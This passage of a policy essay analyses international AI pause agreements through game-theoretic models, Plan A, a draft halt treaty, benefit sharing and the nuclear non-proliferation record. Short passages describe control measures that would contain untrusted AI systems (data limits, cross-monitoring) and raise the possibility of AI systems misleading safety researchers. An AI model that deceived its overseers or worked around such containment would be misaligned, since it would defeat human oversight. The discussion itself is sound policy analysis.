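A larger stake for the follower would instead make cooperation last longer. If the follower held 55 per cent of the control over advanced AI instead of half, both under the agreement and in a race, cooperation would last until month 25.7. At 45 per cent, it would last only until month 10.8, because the country with the least to gain from cooperating is the most tempted to cheat.

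All these dates depend on what counts as a decisive lead. Gan assumes that the leader loses its position once the follower overtakes its frozen systems. But in the same scenario, when the follower breaks out on the first day and the leader does nothing for 36 months, the leader still restarts on schedule and is first to reach AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, at month 39.6. If only finishing first matters, the follower's breakout would not be decisive and the shrinking window would be much less of a problem.

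### Matched safety research

Gan considers adding a promise that the follower will do as much safety research as the leader. Inspectors would check this as well as the pause. Without this promise, the follower gains safety knowledge only half as fast. Over a 36-month pause in the scenario, matched research cuts the risk of a global catastrophe by about a third, from 2.3 to 1.6 per cent. Gan applies the same proportional cut to the game, which lowers the risk under cooperation from 10 to 6.8 per cent and raises the payoff from cooperation from 2.5 to 2.6.

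This small increase makes a breakout less tempting, so the chance of detection needed to deter it falls from 32 to 27 per cent. It also makes the agreement worth more, so each country will pay up to 1.6 for monitoring instead of 1.5. Together these changes cut the shortest workable window from 6.9 to 5.4 months, and cooperation lasts until month 25.5. Each percentage point removed from the risk under cooperation makes it last about two months longer. Checking the research would add to the cost of monitoring, but the agreement would still last longer than before unless that cost rose by more than 27 per cent.

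The matched-research term matters more if AI advances slowly. When development at full speed takes 36 months instead of 18, a 36-month mutual pause leaves a 10.3 per cent risk of catastrophe, nearly all of it from the follower's less careful programme. Matched research reduces the risk to 1.5 per cent.

Gan's weakest assumption is that matched research makes only cooperation safer. After a breakout, the follower returns to its own safety programme, but it would keep the knowledge it had already gained. Suppose the research cut the risk in every outcome by the same third. Cooperation would still be worth 2.6, but a breakout would be worth 3.5 and a race 1.4. The shortest workable window would then be 12.6 months, longer than the 12 months available at the start, so the agreement could never begin at the baseline cost of monitoring.

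This is a version of offsetting, in which making a race safer also makes the threat of one less frightening. The agreement would last longest if the matched work mainly protected countries that kept to it. Guarding and monitoring the paused systems probably fits this better than general methods for training safer models, which a country could keep using after it left.

### When the danger is much greater

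The risks in the game are milder than those in the scenario behind it, where a race between the two countries carries an 80 per cent risk of catastrophe and a 36-month mutual pause carries 2.3 per cent. Gan finds that greater danger can make an agreement impossible at first, because the leader would no longer respond to a breakout.

By restarting, the leader would win back half of the control over AI. That half is worth 2, but only 0.4 on average with an 80 per cent risk of catastrophe, and developing AI costs 0.6 more than pausing, so the leader would rather wait. The follower knows this, so no amount of inspection deters it from breaking the agreement. Safety research gradually makes a race more survivable, and after 6.1 months the threat to restart becomes believable. From then on, cooperation can last until month 10.4. Something other than the fear of retaliation would have to hold the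 agreement together for its first six months.

If the risk to a single country developing at full speed is 25 per cent instead of the scenario's 75, a race between the two countries carries a 28 per cent risk. The threat is then believable from the start, but they gain much less by cooperating. At the baseline cost of monitoring, the agreement lasts only until month 0.1, and at half that cost until month 5.3.

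These results are much less encouraging than the headline dates, and they come from the same model, with risks taken from its own scenario. The values Gan places on survival and control are guesses in every version. The finding that the window shrinks looks fairly secure, but the month in which cooperation ends is very uncertain.

### Restraint without paid inspection

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh ask when rivals would hold back simply because they can see each other. They model two firms but think the results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. Each firm can set its speed anywhere from 0 to 1 and change it at any time. A safety threshold, such as the state of alignment research, rises at a fixed speed g. There is no danger while both firms are at or below the threshold. If either goes above it, both risk a disaster that would permanently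 end their profits.

A firm that races always moves at full speed, while a firm that paces moves along with the threshold and, when ahead, sometimes waits for its rival to catch up. A firm's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at rate β with its rival's. The danger of racing is measured by the "effective hazard", the constant rate of disaster that would make a race from the threshold exactly as bad as the actual, changing risk does.

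| Effective hazard | Which strategies are equilibria | Range if α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing only | Below 0.5 |
| Between the two limits | Racing and pacing | 0.5 to 1.0 |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing only | Above 1.0 |

The lower limit is the extra profit growth that the firms get when both race rather than pace. If the hazard is smaller than this, the race is worth its risk to them and they cannot sustain restraint. The upper limit is the extra profit growth that one firm gets by keeping up with a rival that will race regardless. If the hazard is larger than this, even a firm facing such a rival does better to slow down for a while.

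Between the limits, the firms are in something like a trust dilemma. In one example, the effective hazard is 0.9 and one firm has a small lead. If its rival will pace after catching up, the leader slows down and gives up the lead. If the rival will race forever, the leader keeps racing, because racing is worth 0.3448 to it and slowing down is worth 0.3396, a difference of less than 2 per cent.

In the version with hidden capability, each firm sees its rival's progress only after a fixed lag, when the rival deploys what it has built. Below the lower limit, pacing fails however short the lag, and at or above the upper limit, it survives any lag. In between, it generally survives only if the lag is short enough, because a longer lag lets a firm that cheats build a bigger lead before its rival responds. With a constant hazard, a discount rate of 3 for future profits and the table's other values,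 the firms can tolerate a lag about four times as long at a hazard of 0.8 as at 0.6. Requiring developers to disclose their internal models promptly might therefore replace some of the inspection that Gan's countries have to buy.

The model takes the rate of safety progress, g, as given. Neither firm can spend money to raise it, so the model can explain why rivals would delay but not why they would pay for safety research. It also suggests that such research would make delay easier to sustain. If the hazard is constant, raising g from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers the two limits from 0.5 and 1.0 to 0.1 and 0.2, because firms that pace give up less growth. Those firms also speed up by the full amount of the improvement, but this offsetting is harmless because they stay at the threshold. Both firms would gain from a faster-rising threshold no matter who paid for it, so each would prefer the other to pay.

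### Matching each other's spending

An agreement can overcome this by making each country's safety spending depend on the other's. In the earlier safety-spending example, with a loser's share of 40 per cent, a unit of safety that cost 1 returned 0.9 to the leader and 0.6 to the follower, so neither bought it. If each promises to match the other's spending, a country that pays 1 gets two units of safety, which return 1.8 to the leader and 1.2 to the follower, so both pay.

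Matching also removes a conflict between two aims of benefit sharing. Without matching, the loser's share in these examples had to be above about 34 per cent to stop countries from cutting corners, but below 33 per cent to keep the leader paying for safety on its own. With equal matching, the leader pays at any share below 67 per cent and the follower at any share above 33 per cent, so an agreement can meet both aims with any share between about 34 and 67 per cent.

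If the loser's share is smaller, the countries can divide the cost unequally. At a share of 20 per cent, a matched pair of units returns only 0.6 to the follower, so the follower would refuse to pay 1 for it. But if the follower pays a fifth of the cost of each unit, it spends 0.2 and receives 0.3, while the leader spends 0.8 and receives 1.2. Dividing the cost in the same proportion as the gains gives both countries a reason to buy any safety measure that is worth its total cost.

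The example assumes that the second unit is as useful as the first and that the follower's money protects the leading project. If the follower spends its half making its own harmless systems safer, the leader still gets only 0.9 for each 1 it spends and has no reason to continue.

Each country also has an incentive to fake its contribution. A follower that does so saves 1 and loses only 0.6. Suppose the leader withdraws its own unit whenever it detects a fake. The follower then gets 0.2 if it spends honestly, 0.6 if it fakes undetected and nothing if it is caught. To deter faking, the leader therefore needs at least a 67 per cent chance of detecting it. The follower needs only an 11 per cent chance of detecting a fake by the leader, because the leader would save 1 but lose 0.9. Matching therefore requires closer checks on the follower, which has the smaller stake, than on the leader. The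 checks on the follower must also be closer than those in Gan's game, where a 32 per cent chance of detection deters a breakout.

### Checking safety spending

Inspectors can check some kinds of safety investment much more easily than others. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists what they could verify now or in the near future: how much computing power a developer has, where it is, how the developer divides it between training models and running them, where its training data came from, and whether it has complied with safety evaluations. A delay in training is therefore relatively easy to check, since an inspector needs to confirm only that a training run did not happen. Testing is harder to check, but an inspector can attend a test or repeat it.

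Research is difficult to verify because distinguishing between training and running models doesn't show the purpose of either. A developer could classify a run of reinforcement learning from human feedback as either safety research or product development. Salaries and any other spending on work with two purposes raise the same problem.

Even partial relabelling of capability research as safety research would waste some of the agreement's benefit. Gan assumes that half of the normal rate of safety learning needs no dedicated computing power, while the other half grows with the square root of the share of computing power used for safety. Raising that share from 5 to 25 per cent then makes learning 62 per cent faster. If half of the added computing power goes to relabelled capability research, learning is only 37 per cent faster, and that half speeds up the race.

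Measuring results instead of spending would avoid this, but nobody knows how to do it well. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that an ideal agreement might allow dangerous development only after international approval of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe. It mostly uses limits on training compute instead, because AI safety is not understood well enough to support a discussion of the better rule. Finke describes a general trade-off in which the conditions that best capture real safety are the hardest to verify. Companies with money at stake would also work towards whatever condition the treaty named, whether or not meeting it made anything safer.

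Finke suggests having a council of experts judge solutions to problems chosen in advance, like the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics. Countries would find it hard to meet this standard by relabelling capability research as safety research, but it would reward only progress on the listed problems. Countries could also require each party to share the results of all matched research with the other. A country that disguised capability research as safety research would then give its rival the results. This would remove most of the competitive reason for relabelling, though both countries' systems would become more capable.

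### Plan A

The most detailed public proposal for an agreement that combines a verified slowdown with safety research is *AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026 as a recommendation, not a prediction. In its scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence. They locate nearly all the world's AI chips, move them to data centres that both countries audit, and raise a shared limit on AI capability. In 2035 they pause at AI that matches the best human experts, and in 2040 they continue beyond that level. Other countries follow the rules in exchange for data centres, access to the models and a share of the wealth. However, Scott Alexander, who did some of the writing, describes these benefits in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) as more a gesture than a necessity.

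Plan A relies more on giving safety researchers extra time, labour and access than on a safety budget. During the pause, very large numbers of expert-level AI systems work on alignment. Because nobody yet knows whether these systems are trustworthy, the plan depends on control. Guards and limits on outgoing data keep the systems inside their data centres, AI systems from other companies and countries monitor them, and people investigate anything suspicious. Alexander accepts that these methods would not contain a superintelligence, so the pause comes before one exists.

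The *AI 2040 Transparency Plan*, one of its supplements, recommends publishing nearly all frontier AI research, including code and experiments but not the trained models themselves. Under the plan, anyone could buy computing time in the research data centres and run experiments on the newest models. Many alignment researchers work outside the leading companies and currently cannot do this. A company would also have less reason to race for better algorithms if its competitors could copy them immediately.

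The plan also relies on publication to deal with relabelling. It predicts that countries will agree on "safety taxes", costs that developers bear for the sake of safety, and that a public able to search the research logs will be harder to fool than a few overworked auditors. The prediction about the public is plausible for hidden training runs. Logs would also show what an experiment did, but people could still disagree about whether it counted as safety research. Even so, the logs would be a great improvement on current practice. According to *Total research transparency would be nice*, outside evaluators now have to justify in advance every piece of information about a company's models that they want to publish.

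The supplement acknowledges that openness could encourage "safety theater". A company that cannot hide embarrassing results may avoid looking for them, most likely by running fewer tests of whether its models misbehave. A spending target would probably make this worse, because the company could meet it with projects that are unlikely to embarrass it.

Openness also helps covert programmes. The supplement very roughly estimates that 67 per cent of new algorithmic progress would leak under full publication, compared with 47 per cent if auditors released edited reports and 14 per cent if researchers could not leave the site. In Gan's model, halving the rate at which the leader's ideas spread lengthens the follower's catch-up time from 12 to 14.9 months, so spreading them faster should shorten it. Plan A accepts this risk because it treats bad regulation as a greater concern than secret projects.

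They estimate that inspectors could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips and that a country hiding the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Gan's response window, a year or less, is the time a follower would need to catch up with frozen systems using its normal research programme and borrowed ideas. The two figures describe different events, but the gap between them shows how much depends on limiting a cheating country to a small hidden stock of chips. If a country could seize its audited data centres and use them openly, the estimate of more than a decade would not apply.

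A reader of the launch post objected that limits on data centres would not stop researchers from discovering a much more efficient learning algorithm, which could make dangerous AI possible on modest hardware. The reader wanted legal restrictions on sharing such ideas. Defenders replied that Plan A tries to slow algorithmic progress by steering developers towards improvements that come from more computing power. One of its authors added that restricting what researchers can say would make it harder for the public to judge safety cases.

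That reply creates a difficulty, because growing computing power shortens Gan's response window. Plan A's pause lasts 60 months, and none of Gan's dates for a 36-month pause is later than month 32. A 60-month pause would need much cheaper monitoring, slower growth in computing power or a reason to comply other than fear of a restarted race.

Critics also object to the plan's aims. Semafor reports that accelerationists, who want AI to advance quickly, reject the idea that superintelligence would inevitably destroy humanity. Others doubt that the pause would be long enough. Alexander argues for ending it within a decade or two because arms agreements tend to collapse, and notes that the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. But Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, doubts that researchers will solve alignment in time, according to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of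 an interview with him. Plan A allows the pause to continue if they have not, but the countries would then be relying on an agreement that its supporters expect to weaken.

### The 2025 draft agreement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes stricter terms. Its draft agreement would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, under a council that initially consists of the United States and China. Scher, Abecassis and their colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that superintelligence could cause human extinction.

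The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations, which is less than some existing models used, and requires approval for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. The council could also limit how many AI chips the world produces each year, to prevent countries from stockpiling enough to quickly break out of the agreement.

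Under the draft agreement, a technical body could authorise otherwise forbidden training for safety evaluations. The agreement would also commit the parties to support research on better ways to monitor chips, which is a direct investment in control. But its articles on training and research set no amount that countries must spend on AI safety. The conditions for lifting the halt might include a years-long record of solving alignment problems and an established consensus that the methods work, which would give a country that wants the benefits of more advanced AI a reason to pay for alignment research.

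Two problems weaken that incentive. If one country's research ends the halt, it ends for everyone, so each country can wait for the others to fund the research. A country that expects to lose the race afterwards may also not want the halt to end, and either member of the council could veto a relaxation. Finke warns that some parties may work to keep an agreement in place after AI has become safe enough to continue. A matching rule would address the incentive to wait for others' funding, but not the incentive to prolong the halt.

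The draft's most disputed feature is its ban on research into more efficient AI chips and into improvements to general training methods that would greatly increase capability. Scher and colleagues argue that limits on training alone would become ineffective, because the computing power needed to reach a given capability falls to a third of its previous level each year. An alignment method that also made training more effective could fall under the ban, and the technical body would have to decide case by case. This creates a second relabelling risk, because researchers could describe forbidden capability work as safety work to get it approved.

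To enforce the ban, inspectors would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the leading companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff, of whom a few hundred may be essential. They concede that a few people with ordinary computers could go undetected. One precedent they cite is the International Science and Technology Center, which from 1994 paid former Soviet nuclear scientists to do peaceful work so that they would not sell their skills. A similar fund could be a gentler way to move AI researchers from capability to safety work, and inspectors could count the people it employed more easily than classify a laboratory's budget.

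Critics might also fear that tracking researchers and centralising chips would help authoritarian governments. Scher and colleagues accept that risk but consider it smaller than the danger of a few people controlling a superintelligence. They acknowledge that neither government is worried enough to sign, and suggest introducing the terms in stages.

They disagree most directly with Plan A about whether AI can do the safety research. They call relying on automated alignment research "an irresponsible gamble", because early expert-level systems may be neither trustworthy nor controllable, and systems capable enough to solve the problem may already be too dangerous to build. Plan A's supporters expect control to work up to that level, and they fear that a long halt would collapse before people solved the problem with weaker tools. The models of verification cannot settle this. Gan, for example,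 assumes that a month of safety research produces as much knowledge with weak AI as with strong AI. If stronger systems make the research much more productive, an early halt gives up more safety than Gan calculates. If they mislead the people studying them, research during a later pause could reach wrong conclusions about safety.

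## When wider cooperation conflicts with safety

An agreement between only the United States and China would leave out countries that could host data centres, buy chips or eventually build dangerous AI systems themselves. Including these countries can make an agreement safer, but sharing technology with them can turn them into competitors, and negotiators may weaken the terms to persuade more countries to sign.

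### What members could share

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) divides benefits into money, access to AI systems, and development resources such as computing power, data and skilled staff. A benefit's effect on safety depends mostly on how much it helps the recipient build its own advanced AI and whether the provider can take it back.

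| Benefit | What the recipient gets | Can the provider withdraw it? | Effect on the recipient's incentives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Funds for any purpose | Only payments not yet made | Makes losing less bad, but can pay for a rival programme |
| Supervised model access | Use of a model that the provider runs | Yes, at any time | Less need for its own model, but fear of dependence |
| Computing power | The means to run or train models | Yes if rented, no if the provider has delivered the chips | Makes its own development cheaper |
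| Model weights | A model it can run and modify alone | No | Gives it a starting point for competing |

Even a grant for hospitals can help pay for an AI programme, because a government that would have built the hospitals anyway can spend its own money on AI instead. Money therefore carries some risk, though it looks like the safest thing to share because it contains no technology.

Under supervised access, recipients send requests to a model on the provider's computers. The provider can refuse dangerous requests, limit changes to the model and cut off a country that breaks the rules. The recipient gets much of the model's usefulness without the means to build a rival model. However, a country that relies on foreign AI for public services has reason to fear being cut off, so it may keep its own AI programme in reserve.

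A provider that rents out computing power can adjust or end the supply. Dennis and colleagues suggest that it could also classify customers' workloads to check that nobody is training a high-risk model. A provider has no such control over chips it has delivered, unless future chips contain reliable built-in controls, which need much more research. A country without skilled staff can make only limited use of computing power, so the danger is greatest where the recipient already has a serious AI programme.

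Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. Argüello (2025), in *Toward a Dual-Risk Framework for AI Governance*, points out that nobody can recall released weights or shut down the copies. The provider therefore cannot undo the release if the model later proves dangerous. Still, *Beyond the Binary* (2026) reports that models with public weights are rapidly catching up with closed ones, so an agreement to keep weights private may only delay the spread of a given capability.

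Gan's model of racing firms gives some idea of the harm a new competitor could do. In the model, two firms put 11 per cent of their computing power into capability research, three put in 50 per cent, and four put in 95 per cent, the maximum allowed. The risk of catastrophe rises from 53 per cent with two firms to 75 per cent with three and 81 per cent with four. These figures assume that a new firm adds risk only by making the others race harder. When Gan lets each firm also add its own danger, the total risk still rises with the number of firms.

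### Sharing discoveries to prevent a race

Sharing technology can also reduce the number of competitors. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) model a bargain in which a leader shares some of its discoveries and a laggard stays out of the race. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear technology and checks that they are not building weapons.

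In the model, two states accumulate basic AI discoveries until one reaches transformative AI, a breakthrough that ends the race. In each period, a state can spend 1 unit on research, which sometimes produces a discovery and sometimes causes an accident that harms both states. A state gets the whole benefit of a discovery unless the other state also has it, in which case they split the benefit.

Under the bargain, the laggard does no research. Each time the leader makes a new discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. If either breaks the bargain, cooperation ends for good.

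In one example, each discovery is worth 0.9 per period, and a state doing research makes one in 40 per cent of periods. Sharing an older discovery lowers the leader's income by 0.45, so each new one adds a net 0.45 instead of 0.9. In return, the leader is certain to reach transformative AI first. Each state's expected loss from accidents also falls from 0.5 to 0.25 per period, because only one of them is experimenting. The laggard receives discoveries as often, on average, as it would have made them, and saves the cost of research, but it gives up its chance of reaching transformative AI first.

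Whether the leader and the laggard both accept the bargain depends on the size of the gap between them. If the leader is one discovery ahead, the laggard prefers to race. If the leader is three or more ahead, it stops sharing because it would probably win anyway. Both keep the bargain only when the gap is two, which Stafford and Trager call the Goldilocks effect. If basic discoveries are worth much less, a laggard that is far enough behind gives up without a bargain. If they are worth much more, the two sides won't both keep the bargain at any gap.

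Higher stakes can make this bargain easier, because the leader has more to fear from a race. In the example, the loser loses 4 per period. If that loss were only 1, the laggard would accept the bargain at any gap, but the leader would refuse it at every gap.

Stafford and Trager also find cases where a deal holds if the leader shares technology but not if it only pays the laggard. With payments alone, the gap keeps growing until the laggard can no longer threaten to race, and the leader stops paying. The laggard foresees this and starts racing earlier, so the deal collapses. Sharing technology keeps the laggard close enough to punish the leader for breaking its promise. This reduces the commitment problem described earlier, at least until the leader reaches transformative AI.

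The bargain can hold despite some secrecy. If transformative AI is likely to be many periods away, or accidents are common or severe, secret research may not be worth the money and risk to the laggard. When the laggard cannot see the leader's discoveries, the leader can instead share one at fixed intervals. But if a run of bad luck leaves the leader with nothing to share, the laggard cannot tell this from cheating, and the bargain ends.

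### Where the bargain could fail

The model assumes that the laggard can use shared discoveries without risk because the leader has already tested them. This assumption is reasonable for some accidents but not for deliberate misuse, since an AI system that works as intended can still help someone attack a computer network. The model also has only two countries, so shared technology cannot leak to a third.

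Another doubtful assumption is that discoveries do not make later research faster. AI increasingly helps researchers build better AI, so a laggard with several years of shared discoveries might catch up much faster than the leader expected. Stafford and Trager also do not try to measure a "unit" of knowledge, which the parties would have to do to keep the gap constant. Dennis and colleagues warn that sharing could instead narrow the gap and draw a laggard into a race it would otherwise have avoided.

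Timing is also a problem, because technology works and money fails only when basic discoveries come quickly but transformative AI is probably far off. Governments that expect transformative AI within a few years would gain less from technology's advantage over money.

Finally, the model does not include safety investment, so accidents fall only because fewer states do research. Stafford and Trager expect that removing a competitor would also reduce the pressure to cut corners. This is plausible, but a secure leader could free ride or spend the money on something other than safety.

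### Publishing everything

Gan finds an even stronger case for openness among firms in one country. If every firm published its capability findings immediately, all of them would work from the same state of the art. No firm could get ahead, so they would no longer compete for the prize.

Full publication would also remove the hazard externality, which is each firm's disregard for the danger its speed creates for the others. A firm that reached its gains a month sooner would also bring every other firm's gains forward by a month, which would add to the danger from all of them. The firms would therefore slow to the pace of Gan's common rule, and the risk of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 6 per cent without any limit on speed.

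Gan argues that publication would have less effect in practice because firms may publish late, keep some research private, or help foreign rivals that publish nothing. Even a short delay restores part of the contest. With Gan's parameter values, a three-month lead makes a firm 1.25 times as likely as a rival to win the prize, and a six-month lead makes it 1.6 times as likely.

Foreign rivals are the biggest obstacle to using this result in an international agreement. If American firms published everything and Chinese firms did not, the Chinese firms could add their private findings to everything the Americans knew. Firms in both countries would have to publish, and each country would need assurance that the other was not holding back its best work. Published findings would also reach countries outside the agreement, although limits on computing power could stop some of them from using the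 findings.

Both models therefore support sharing capability only if the recipients give up something that affects the race. The recipients stop their own research in Stafford and Trager's bargain and publish it in Gan's. A country that shares capability without getting either in return only helps a competitor.

### The record of civilian nuclear assistance

Civilian nuclear technology is the closest historical test of such a bargain. Under the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them, and all members promised to help one another with peaceful nuclear technology. Stafford and Trager cite an estimate that about 40 countries can build nuclear weapons, but only nine have done so. They credit this success partly to the treaty and partly to other causes, such as protection by nuclear-armed allies.

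In 2009, political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann published a study of more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. He found that countries receiving peaceful assistance were more likely to start weapons programmes and to succeed in building a bomb. The link was strongest for countries that faced security threats. Civilian assistance gives a country trained scientists, materials and experience, which make a weapons programme cheaper if its government later wants one. Stafford and Trager also cite studies by Matthew Kroenig and by Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow as evidence that assistance can spread weapons.

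Fuhrmann's own study, however, found that countries in the NPT were less likely to start a weapons programme, and Rebecca Davis Gibbons found that the prospect of assistance persuaded some countries to join the treaty. This was partly because most major suppliers began to require recipients to join non-proliferation agreements after India's nuclear test in 1974. That test used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Assistance could therefore make weapons easier to build while its conditions made countries less likely to build them.

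The size of each effect is hard to establish. Some governments may have sought civilian help because they already wanted a bomb, and others may have joined the NPT because they had no interest in one. These motives would make assistance look more dangerous, and the treaty more effective, than they were. Historians also dispute whether the treaty was a trade of civilian assistance for giving up weapons. Dane Swango argues that the United States was not committed in 1968 to helping countries that gave up weapons, and that it helped some countries outside the treaty. Stafford and Trager reply that the promise of assistance was still essential for persuading the countries that gave up weapons to join.

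The nuclear record supports attaching conditions to AI cooperation from the start, since suppliers could not take back what they had taught before 1974. It also suggests that the recipient's security situation matters as much as the technology being shared. A country that feels threatened has more reason to turn shared AI to military use, whatever it intended when it signed.

Comparing AI to civilian nuclear technology probably makes sharing AI look safer than it is. Turning a civilian nuclear programme into a military one takes years and special materials, whereas a single AI model can do medical research and help to plan a cyberattack on the same day.

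### More members or stricter terms

Political scientists call the choice between many members and strict terms a trade-off between a treaty's breadth and depth. In 1996 George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued that countries usually comply with treaties because most treaties require little more than the members would have done anyway. Wide membership and high compliance may therefore be a sign of weak terms.

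Suppose five countries each run an AI project that adds 4 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe, for a total of 20 per cent. Loose terms would halve the risk from each member's project, and all five countries would sign. Strict terms would cut that risk by 90 per cent, but some countries would refuse to sign.

| Agreement | Total risk |
|---|---|
| None | 20% |
| Loose terms, five members | 10% |
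| Strict terms, two members | 12.8% |
| Strict terms, three members | 9.2% |
| Strict terms, five members | 2% |

If at least three countries join, the strict agreement is slightly better. But if the two outsiders respond to the members' restraint by racing harder, and this raises the risk from their projects by more than 10 per cent, the loose agreement is safer.

Which countries join also matters, because an agreement can include most of the world's countries and still miss most of the risk. Suppose the leader's project creates 12 percentage points of the risk and the other four create 2 each. Strict terms for the leader alone would cut the total to 9.2 per cent, while strict terms for only the other four would leave it at 12.8 per cent.

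Michael Gilligan showed in 2004 that the trade-off between breadth and depth depends on every member having the same obligations. If the leader in this example accepted strict terms and the other four accepted loose ones, the risk would fall to 5.2 per cent. The NPT also sets different rules for different members, but its tightest limits apply to the countries without nuclear weapons. An AI agreement would need to place its tightest limits on the leading countries, which are also the ones best able to refuse them.

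Bringing more countries into an agreement can change its terms, as happened with the NPT. The United States and the Soviet Union first agreed on little more than a ban on spreading weapons. Other countries objected to a permanent division between nuclear "haves" and "have-nots", and the superpowers added promises to share technology. The final text also required that inspections "avoid hampering" members' economic or technological development. These changes brought in countries whose membership mattered, but they also spread nuclear knowledge and gave members an argument against intrusive inspections.

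### The Paris Call and the UN proposal

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, agreed on 9 November 2026 at a meeting hosted by French President Emmanuel Macron, has the weaknesses of both a narrow agreement and a loose one. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists six signatory countries: France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain. Neither the United States nor China signed, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions.

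Ten companies also signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, so the signatories include some of the most advanced American developers but not their government. Google and Meta did not sign, so a signatory that delayed a model for safety could still fall behind a domestic rival. A company cannot promise that its government will inspect anyone or share anything.

The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) commits its signatories to shutdown mechanisms, outside testing "where appropriate", shared alerts about serious incidents, and a common framework for evaluating advanced models and managing their risks. The text stresses the urgency of "tangible and immediate results", but it sets no deadlines or common risk limits. Without common limits, two developers can test the same model, find the same danger and reach opposite decisions about releasing it. The French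 safety group CeSIA criticised the declaration as too weak.

Shared alerts about one model may still help other developers avoid the same failure. A common method for testing models would also make a later agreement easier to check. But the declaration gives signatories no new financial reason to invest in safety, and a developer that already has outsiders test its models may not have to change anything.

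A narrower declaration, on protecting children from AI, attracted far more countries. Dozens signed it at about the same time, according to The National's *UAE joins French AI safety declaration to protect children* (2026). Protecting children is popular and does not require a country to give up a lead in AI. The contrast suggests that participation depends more on an agreement's subject and what it requires countries to give up than on enthusiasm for international cooperation.

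Later the same month, Al Jazeera reported that UN Secretary-General António Guterres had called on countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight. The UN could bring in countries that the Paris Call left out, and independent oversight would go further than the Paris signatories' promises. But a framework that needs every major power's consent can be no stricter than the most reluctant of them will accept, and a short deadline gives negotiators another reason to drop disputed terms.

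The NPT took longer, even though the two leading powers had agreed on its core, a ban on transfers of nuclear weapons technology, by the end of 1966. The UN General Assembly approved the final text about 18 months later, in June 1968. The United States and China have no comparable agreement on AI.

A framework could instead start with modest terms and add limits later. The 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer set no binding cuts, but countries added them two years later in the Montreal Protocol. Within a year, a UN framework might create common incident reports and an oversight body while the leading AI countries negotiated stricter limits among themselves. But governments might treat the framework as the finished agreement and never adopt those limits.

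### Rewarding members that comply

Conditional benefits could ease both conflicts. A country could receive supervised access to advanced models in return for not building its own, and negotiators could offer benefits to reluctant countries instead of weakening the safety terms. Dennis and colleagues describe a proposal by Cullen O'Keefe modelled on Atoms for Peace, the American programme that shared civilian nuclear technology in the 1950s. Members of the proposed alliance would commit to safe AI development and keep high-risk models from countries outside it.

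Suppose a country would lose 6 units of value by accepting strict safety terms and gain 4 in extra protection. It will sign only if membership brings another benefit worth more than 2. An offer worth 3 is enough, but only if the country cannot get the same thing elsewhere. If a free model or a rival supplier already provides half of that benefit, membership adds only 1.5, and the country stays out.

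AI may spread through ordinary markets so quickly that governments have little left to offer, a problem Dennis and colleagues call redundancy. Competition between the United States and China makes this worse, because a country that one of them cuts off can turn to the other. Conditional offers are therefore strongest when the benefits are scarce and hard to copy, such as large amounts of computing power or access to the most advanced models. But these benefits are also the most likely to create a competitor if the conditions fail.

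The Montreal Protocol avoided some of these difficulties by combining rewards with penalties. It gave developing countries more time to comply and later a fund to cover their costs, while members restricted trade in ozone-depleting chemicals with countries outside the agreement. But no member expected those chemicals to bring military dominance, and substitutes for them were available.

### Who judges compliance

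A provider that judges its own recipients has a conflict of interest. It can save money by declaring that a poor country has failed, or overlook a breach by an ally whose support it needs. If recipients expect verdicts to depend on politics, they have a reason to shift money from safety to diplomacy.

An international body with technical staff would be more credible, especially if it published its reasons and allowed appeals. It could use the inspection methods described earlier, but someone would still have to decide how serious a breach was and whether a country could regain its benefits. If the largest providers could veto those decisions, the body would have little independence.

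The leading countries would also need to be under its authority. Conditional benefits give recipients a reason to comply, but the country providing them has none to lose, even though its systems are probably the most dangerous. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* argues that broad cooperation must not reduce the accountability of leading developers and states. An agreement could require the leaders to deposit money that they would lose if they broke the rules, or let other members stop supplying chips and chipmaking equipment to a leader that did.

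### Whether anyone would withhold the benefits

A condition has no effect if the recipient expects the provider to ignore a breach. Suppose that by cutting off the recipient, the provider would lose sales and goodwill worth 3 and gain better future compliance worth 2. The provider would do better to continue the benefits, and the recipient knows this.

The provider might still enforce the rule to discourage other countries from breaking it. If preventing breaches elsewhere were worth another 2 to the provider, the cut-off would be worthwhile. The threat is therefore more believable in a large agreement, if members see clear evidence of the breach. By suspending only part of the benefit at first, the provider would lose less than it would from a complete cut-off, and the recipient would have a reason to correct the problem before losing the rest.

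Recipients also have reason to doubt that the promised money will arrive. Dennis and colleagues note that only five of 31 wealthy countries met the UN's target for foreign aid in 2023. If a government expects the money to stop anyway, the threat of losing it for a breach is weak. An independent fund that held the money in advance would make both the reward and the penalty more believable.

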